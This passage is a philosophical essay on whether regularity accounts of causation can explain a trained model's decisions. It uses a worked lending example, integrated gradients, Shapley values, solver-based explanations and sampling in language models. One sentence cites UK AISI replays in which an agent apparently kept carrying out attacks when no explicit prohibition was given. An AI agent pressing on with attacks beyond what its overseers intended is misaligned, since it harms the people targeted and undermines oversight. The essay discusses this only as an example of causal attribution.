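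The revised condition applies to every fact we set aside, including the candidate, except those that lie before or after the candidate on a causal path. The absence of poison is neither a cause nor an effect of the antidote, so the condition requires it to be deviant. It is not deviant, so the antidote is again not a cause.

If the lender expects applicants to complete the form, the condition correctly implies that Ana's completing it is not a cause. Leaving it incomplete would break that norm, so completing it is not deviant. Without such a norm, completing the form is treated like any other event and counts as a cause.

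Her low income is harder to classify. If we describe it as the presence of low pay, it may be deviant, but if we describe it as the absence of good pay, it is deviant only if it breaks a norm. The same problem would arise for a dark pixel or a neuron with a negative value, since neither is clearly an event or an absence.

The result is stranger in Ben's case if low income, high debt and completing the form are all normal at his lender. To test his default, we have to set aside either his income or his debt as well. Both are normal, so the default fails the condition. The other three features fail because they are normal themselves. So nothing seems to have caused Ben's refusal. That verdict is plausible for the bodyguard's antidote, but not for an unusual default that is enough to get anyone who completes the form refused.

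The deviancy condition is more helpful with omissions. In UK AISI's replays, the lack of an explicit prohibition was a but-for cause of most of the continued attacks. Under the deviancy condition, it counts as a cause only if the testers should have included a prohibition, which is probably what people would dispute. Andreas and Günther acknowledge that they say little about what norms are, and without an account of norms, their theory can't be used to settle the dispute.

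Baumgartner regards causation as objective and prefers to keep norms out of it, but he has shown how a regularity theory could include them by ignoring the least typical situation. In the poisoning example, this is the case where the coffee contains both poison and antidote. Without that case, the drinker dies if and only if there is poison, so the antidote drops out of the formula, much as Ana's form does when the field contains only complete applications. However, Andreas and Günther point out that the absence of poison remains a cause of the survival.

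Counterfactual accounts borrow from outside the model in similar ways.

| Device | What someone must supply | What happens to Ana's form |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie's field | the circumstances to hold fixed | nobody can name it as a cause |
| Deviancy condition | what is normal for each factor | it is not a cause if completing forms is the norm |
| Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking | which whole situations are more normal | it is a cause but ranks last |
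| Halpern's definition of explanation | what the listener considers possible | it drops out if the listener knows about it |
| Contrast with approval | the alternative outcome | it drops out because approved applicants completed theirs |

The first two devices come from regularity theorists and the other three from counterfactual or contrastive accounts. Philosophers on both sides have used deviancy. In one version of Dmitri Gallow's 2021 counterfactual theory, a cause and its effect must both be deviant, so an antidote to real poison does not cause the drinker's survival, because surviving is normal. Andreas and Günther recommend that Gallow apply the requirement only to causes.

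### Knowing that and knowing why

Another argument for logic-based accounts is that explanation needs a logic of its own. In ordinary logic, the fact that a road is slippery may imply that it is wet, but the slipperiness does not explain the wetness. Alexander Bochman's 2021 book sets out a causal calculus he developed for this purpose. Its rules have the form "wet ⇒ slippery", in which the left side explains the right. The arrow obeys the usual rules for implication, except that a statement does not explain itself unless someone lists it as needing no explanation.

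The rules for the lender are A ∧ I ∧ D ⇒ R and A ∧ F ⇒ R, and we take the entries on the form as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bochman counts one fact as a cause of another if we can infer the second from the first in a given context, but not from the context alone. The inference must also follow a causal path that was active on that occasion. Ana's refusal follows from her debt in the context of her form and income, but it also follows from her form in the context of her income and debt. The calculus therefore gives her form, income and debt the same role.

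*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) uses the calculus to define when an AI system knows why something is true. It starts from Aristotle's example of the planets, whose nearness explains why they don't twinkle. Someone who infers from the lack of twinkling that the planets are near knows *that* they are near but not *why*, because the reasoning runs from effect to cause. Under the paper's definition, a system knows why a statement is true if it can derive the statement from facts that need no explanation, using causal rules and no other observations.

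They argue that a system needs this second kind of knowledge to predict the effects of an intervention. In their example, the sky is cloudy half the time. It rains 60 per cent of the time when cloudy and never when sunny. A sensor turns on a sprinkler beside a road 10 per cent of the time when cloudy and 70 per cent when sunny. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet 90 per cent of the time, and a wet road is slippery 80 per cent of the time.

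- If we *see* that the sprinkler is off, the probability of cloud rises to 75 per cent, so the road is slippery with a probability of 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324. (The paper prints 0.432, but its own formula gives 0.324.)
- If we *switch* the sprinkler off, the probability of cloud stays at 50 per cent, so the road is slippery with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.

A system that has data only on how often these things occur together can calculate the first figure but not the second. This is a good argument for causal rules over statistics alone, but it does not favour regularity accounts over counterfactual ones. Eelink and colleagues prove that any yes/no structural causal model without loops translates into their system and represents knowledge of why.

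Eelink and colleagues also correct a fault in Bochman's calculus. Suppose each of two neighbouring houses can set the other on fire. The calculus allows both to burn even if nothing else started a fire, because each fire explains the other. Their correction rules this out by requiring every explanation to start from facts that need no explanation. An ordinary classifier computes in one direction only, so it does not have this problem.

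The list of facts that need no explanation is a kind of background, but unlike Mackie's field, it contains facts that an explanation in the calculus cites. Nobody can cite a fact in the field as a cause. The translation from structural causal models also treats every absence as needing no explanation, such as the fact that no train is leaving a station. What needs explaining therefore depends on how someone labelled the output. If the lender's model records approvals instead of refusals, Ana's refusal is just the absence of an approval and needs no explanation.

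Eelink and colleagues apply their definition to causal models and Bayesian networks, which represent causal links as probabilities, but the definition also fits a trained classifier. A diagnostic program may correctly infer a disease from symptoms, but it does not identify why the patient is ill. An engineer with the program's equations and the list of symptoms can still know why it printed "disease".

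Few people seem to have argued that regularity accounts are better at finding the triggers of a trained model's decisions. Computer scientists who favour logic-based explanations of classifiers, such as Marques-Silva, mainly stress the guarantees these explanations offer. Star's program comes closer, but it explained a firm's plans instead of a model's outputs, and people had to tell it which facts were conditions.

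### What plays the part of the field in practice

Most tools for explaining models have something like a field, though their users may call it a baseline or a reference input. Integrated gradients, one of the tools tested against B-ReX, divides the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input. Each feature receives

(actual value − reference value) × average slope,

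where the slope is the rate at which the output changes with that feature, averaged along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. For applicants without a default, we can write the lender's rule as R = A × I × D and calculate the shares for Ana.

| Reference application | A (complete) | I (low income) | D (high debt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, no bad marks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
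| Complete, no bad marks | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete, low income only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete, low income and high debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A feature with the same value in both applications receives 0, however the model uses it. Here, an all-zero reference represents an incomplete application rather than a neutral one, and it gives the form as much credit as the debt. The second row is the natural choice for a refusal letter.

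Image tools have the same problem. If ReX covers pixels with black, uncovering a pixel that was already black changes nothing, so the explanation will leave out a penguin's black back even if the network relies on it. Covering pixels with white will leave out the white belly instead.

In activation patching, the field is whatever the original and corrupted prompts share. If the corrupted version of "The manager" were a string of random words instead of "The managers", components that detect the need for a verb would also appear as causes. A regularity account requires the guarantee to hold throughout the field, but a single corrupted prompt tests only one alternative. Researchers could come closer to testing the whole field by using many corrupted prompts that share the same background.

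For a solver, the field is the range of inputs it searches. If the range includes every possible combination of pixels, most images look like random noise, and the explanation may need hundreds of pixels to rule out changes that no camera would produce. If each pixel can change only slightly, as in FAME's tests, almost everything about the image belongs to the field. A range limited to realistic photographs would suit most questions better, but someone would have to define "realistic" precisely enough for a solver to use.

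People who replay an agent's behaviour may also fix a field without meaning to, by leaving a condition such as internet access the same in every run.

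## Are the regularities of a trained model causal?

The lender's model refuses every complete application that shows a recent default, so a regularity account concludes that Ben's default was a cause of his refusal. Mueller objects that regularity theories mistake correlations for causes. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman holds that a trained model is a mathematical object, so its inputs do not cause its outputs at all.

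### Is a regularity only a correlation?

Mueller criticizes Mill's theory for confusing correlation with causation. Mueller gives Mackie's successors more credit for their work on overdetermination, but doubts that anyone could gather evidence for their conditions that would distinguish a cause from a strong correlation. Mueller also notes that many alternatives to counterfactual theories arose because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials. Researchers can set any value in a network, so they have less reason to look for an alternative.

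Correlations mislead when something else fixes both factors, as five o'clock does for the Manchester hooters and the London workers. An investigator rules this out by filling in the application herself. Each row of the lender's 16-row table records an intervention, in which she sets all four features and runs the model. If a complete application (A) with a default (F) guarantees a refusal, the model refuses it for all four combinations of income and debt she could enter. The regularity therefore describes the results of four interventions, which is more than a correlation.

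Mueller is still right that interventions supply the evidence. A single test is easy to run, but a regularity covers every combination of the other features, and there may be too many to test one by one. Someone who cannot see the model's weights cannot use a solver, so she has to sample. If she fixes a few features, fills in the rest at random 1,000 times and gets 1,000 refusals, up to 0.3 per cent of the combinations of the other features could still lead to approval, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

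### When there is only a log

Mueller's objection succeeds against someone who has only a record of past decisions. Suppose a log contains ten complete applications in which low income and default always occur together.

| Low income (I) | High debt (D) | Recent default (F) | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4 | approved |
| no | yes | no | 3 | approved |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | refused |
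| yes | yes | yes | 1 | refused |

Two formulas for refusal (R) fit the records perfectly, R ↔ I and R ↔ F. Neither contains a redundant factor, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish between them. High debt appears to help applicants slightly, since the lender approved three of the four who had it and four of the six who did not.

Three queries are enough to show that both formulas are wrong.

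| Complete application with | If R ↔ I | If R ↔ F | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income only | refused | approved | approved |
| default only | approved | refused | refused |
| low income and high debt only | refused | approved | refused |

The last query is Ana's application. The log does not show why the model refused her, because everyone in it with a low income had also defaulted.

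In a log, a feature that the model ignores can also look like a cause. Janzing and colleagues describe a model that returns its first feature, x₁, and data in which a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both features are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so an output of 1 is 1/2 above average. Shapley values divide this difference between the features, but the split depends on how we fill in a feature whose value is treated as unknown. If we infer the value from the other feature, using their correlation in the data, each feature receives 1/4. If we draw it independently, as in an intervention, x₁ receives 1/2 and x₂ receives 0.

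Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each calculation is useful for some purposes. They trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by both calculations, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the other calculation assigned importance to features that had little effect on the model.

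The result was reversed when the goal was to learn about the world. In a simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined patients' response to a drug, and the model was of a kind that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Scores that accounted for the correlations found more of the 40 genes, because they also gave importance to genes the model had not used. These scores are useful for deciding which genes to test next, but a high score does not show that a gene affects the response. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that correcting such misleading scores requires knowledge of the causal process that produced the data.

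### Correlations inside the network

Setting the inputs does not protect claims about a model's internal parts. Suppose the lender's program has a unit M that copies the default field to a screen for staff, and the decision makes no use of M. M equals F in all 16 applications, so the formula

R ↔ (A ∧ I ∧ D) ∨ (A ∧ M)

fits every row, although M has no effect on the decision. The investigator has set F but only observed M, so M is like the hooters.

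The activations in one layer of a language model may predict whether it will refuse a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that a researcher can predict refusals from that layer, but not that the layer produces them. To support a causal claim, she has to change the activations and see whether refusals change too.

A regularity account can include such tests by treating the researcher's action as another factor. Let O mean that she has switched the copying off, so that M = F ∧ ¬O. If she does this for a complete application whose only bad mark is a default, M is 0 but the model still refuses. The formula with F covers this refusal, but the formula with M does not. Adding A ∧ M to the correct formula covers no further cases, so it is redundant. The theory gives the right answer, but only because the table now includes an intervention on the unit.

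### Does a mathematical function have causes?

Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that even a complete and correct regularity should not be called causal. Training fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, and the resulting program is an abstract specification that the lender can run on any number of computers. If a faulty chip approved Ben, we would say that the computer had malfunctioned, not that the model accepts people with defaults. The model is therefore distinct from any computer that runs it. On this view, Ben's inputs do not cause his refusal, which follows from them mathematically, as 9 follows from squaring 3.

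On Woodward's theory, an intervention on a variable must cause it to change, override its other causes, affect the outcome only through it, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. Buijsman argues that changing a model's input meets all these conditions if we replace causation with counterfactual dependence, so researchers can keep most of their usual methods, including structural equations.

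But this kind of dependence may run in both directions. A tool that finds the nearest approved application gives a definite answer to how the input would have differed if the output had been different. We would still not explain Ben's default by the refusal of his application. Buijsman determines the direction by the order in which any computer must carry out the instructions. The computer reads the form before it prints the decision, and overwriting the decision leaves the form unchanged.

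Some explanations of models do not depend on one event happening before another. If two groups differ in how often they repay, a lender generally cannot approve both groups at the same rate and have the same rate of each kind of error in both. This mathematical limit helps explain why lenders face trade-offs between measures of fairness, but it is not an event that happens before those trade-offs. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, also accepts that explanations can be mathematical or statistical instead of causal.

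### Laws, signals and circuits

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, take the opposite view and apply four standard accounts of scientific explanation to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms:

- One account deduces an event from laws and particular facts. The network's weights serve as the laws and the image's pixel values as the facts.
- A statistical account explains the network's accuracy by its training.
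- A causal account traces the signals that pass from one node to another.
- A mechanistic account describes the parts and what they do, if necessary down to the computer's circuits.

They argue that making a network more complex makes these explanations harder to understand but does not make the network unexplainable.

The first of these accounts resembles a regularity account, since the output follows from a general rule and the facts of the case. But Erasmus and colleagues accept explanations that contain irrelevant material. In their example, someone explaining why salt dissolved adds that it had been hexed. They consider this a worse explanation, but still an explanation. A regularity account excludes the hex because salt dissolves without it. It would also exclude any pixel value not needed for the rating, so it can pick out causes when a full deduction cannot.

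In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects all four applications. Páez argues that a list of weights can't be a law of nature, because laws must be general and the list describes one particular artefact. Calling signals causes is "purely analogical", because the nodes exchange numbers, not physical quantities. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but Páez sees no way to match them to the mathematical operations, especially since each run may use different physical parts.

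The point about laws is a good reply to Erasmus and colleagues, but a weaker objection to a regularity account. "The model refuses every complete application with a default" covers any number of future applicants, even though it concerns only one model. The point about circuits seems too strong. Engineers build computers so that certain voltages stand for certain numbers, and that match exists even if nobody traces it for each decision.

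Páez also argues that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. That would matter to someone trying to infer the weights from the data, but a developer can read them from a file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can change any value in the network. Researchers do, however, find it hard to understand what the weights do together.

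### The function and the run

Buijsman's objection applies to the function but not to a run of the program on a computer. A function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs and involves no events, whereas a run is a physical process. When a clerk entered Ben's default, the electrical state of the lender's computer changed, and the computer issued a refusal. "Ben's default caused his refusal" is a claim about that run, and Buijsman accepts that runs involve causes.

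We can still predict the result of a run from the function, provided that the code has no bugs and the hardware works. A complete application with a default does not guarantee a refusal on a real computer, because the power could fail. We can treat the working computer as part of Mackie's causal field, the background we hold fixed when we ask about the decision. If a memory fault produces a refusal that the function would not output, we have to widen the field to include faulty computers, and we cannot find the cause in any formula for the function.

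Mueller's objection is about evidence, and it can apply both to claims about which function a model computes and to claims about how the model computes it. An outsider working from a log may be wrong about the function, and a researcher who only observes units may be wrong about the mechanism.

### Two programs with one formula

The lender's original program and the version that stops at Ben's default compute the same function, so an input–output formula cannot show that income and debt played no part in the second program's decision. Explanation methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values cannot distinguish the two programs either, because they satisfy implementation invariance, which requires models that always give the same outputs to receive the same feature scores. Janzing and colleagues remark that this requirement is pointless if it concerns functions, because two such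 models are then the same function. It restricts a method only if the scores are meant to describe algorithms, and then it is the wrong requirement for anyone who wants to know which check led to Ben's refusal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. A formula can be explanatorily faithful only if it includes internal variables. For the program that stops early, it must include C, which records a failed income-and-debt check. Even with C included, two formulas fit equally well. One gives A ∧ C as the second route to a refusal, and the other gives A ∧ I ∧ D.

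An investigator who can overwrite C can choose between the two formulas without reading the code. She submits a complete application with no bad marks and sets C to 1. The program refuses it, as the first formula implies and the second does not, so income and debt affect the decision only through C. In a neural network, she must first find the variables that have the same role as C, and several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

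### Applications that nobody could submit

One query that exposed the log's false formulas was an application with a default but no low income. If defaults always lower people's incomes, no real applicant will submit such an application. Critics of interventional methods object that these methods test models on impossible cases, which the training data did not include. The model's outputs for these cases are still facts about the function, but an explanation that also covers them can be longer, as happens with images that no camera would produce.

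Solvers can leave impossible inputs out of the search. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this makes abductive explanations smaller and contrastive explanations larger. But *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that it can also bring correlations back into the explanations. A case similar to the paper's example is a lending model that refuses people with a default and ignores everything else. Suppose everyone with a default has a low income. An applicant with a good income then cannot have a default, so "good income" guarantees approval and therefore counts as an abductive explanation, although the model never uses income.

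The number of such explanations can grow very quickly. Suppose a model uses only one of 21 yes/no features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If all 21 features are 1, any ten of those 20 guarantee the output. The decision then has 184,757 abductive explanations, and only one includes the feature the model uses.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by keeping an explanation only if no other covers all the same possible cases and more. "No default" covers approved applicants with good and low incomes, while "good income" covers only some of them, so they discard "good income". This resembles the step that removed the hooters, because it removes a sufficient condition that adds no cases of its own.

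The solution cannot separate low income from default if they always occur together, as in the log. They cover the same cases, so both remain, and only an impossible query can distinguish them. The method can also discard a feature that the model uses. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. The method explains its output for a pregnant woman by her sex alone, because that covers more cases. An auditor checking for discrimination against pregnant women would want to know that the classifier also uses pregnancy.

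People usually do not know which inputs are possible, so *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* suggests inferring the restrictions from the training data. This is risky for causal questions, because a program that learned from the lender's log that low income and default always go together would exclude the queries that reveal the model's rule.

### Features that come in degrees

Regularity theories are about factors that are present or absent, but many features are amounts. For example, the lender approves an applicant if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. Suppose we call a salary high from $100,000 and savings high from $25,000. High salary and high savings together guarantee approval. But among applicants with high savings and a lower salary, the lender approves someone with a $90,000 salary and $30,000 in savings, and refuses someone with a $50,000 salary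 and the same savings. The table's row for high savings without a high salary therefore contains both decisions, although the model is deterministic.

Finer categories reduce the problem, but they remove it only when they are as fine as the data. We could instead list conditions such as "salary at least $100,000 and savings at least $25,000" or "salary at least $90,000 and savings at least $27,000", choosing each pair so that neither limit could be lower without admitting a rejected applicant. In whole dollars, a complete list has 45,001 conditions. None is redundant, because no other condition covers an applicant who exactly meets its two limits. The list is correct, but the lender's equation gives the same information in one line. For models of this kind, a structural equation summarizes the regularity much better than a list of sufficient conditions.

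### Outputs chosen at random

Language models seem to be a harder case, because the same prompt can lead to different answers. Páez cites repeated sampling as a reason why no class of inputs guarantees an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between a model and a system partly resolves this problem. The network always gives the same probabilities for the same text, and only the separate step that picks each word is random. The network can therefore have exact regularities, such as always giving "refuse" a probability of at least 0.7 after a particular wording.

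The prompt and the random number that the system draws together determine the chosen word, so every sufficient condition for the word must include that number unless the prompt alone guarantees the word. Including the number makes the theory deterministic again but adds a detail that the probabilities do not contain.

Suppose one wording gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3, while another gives "refuse" 0.4 and "refer" (to a member of staff) 0.6. The system draws a number between 0 and 1, adds up the words' probabilities in a fixed order, and outputs the word at which the total first exceeds that number. We can ask how many refusals under the first wording would not have occurred under the second with the same draw.

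| Order of the words | Draws that give "refuse", first wording | Draws that give "refuse", second wording | Refusals that depended on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse, refer, approve | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.4 | 43% |
| refer, refuse, approve | 0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1 | 86% |

The network and its probabilities are the same in both rows. So whether the wording made the difference to a particular refusal depends partly on the order in which a programmer happened to list the words. An investigator who knows the random number and the order can work out whether it did in that run.
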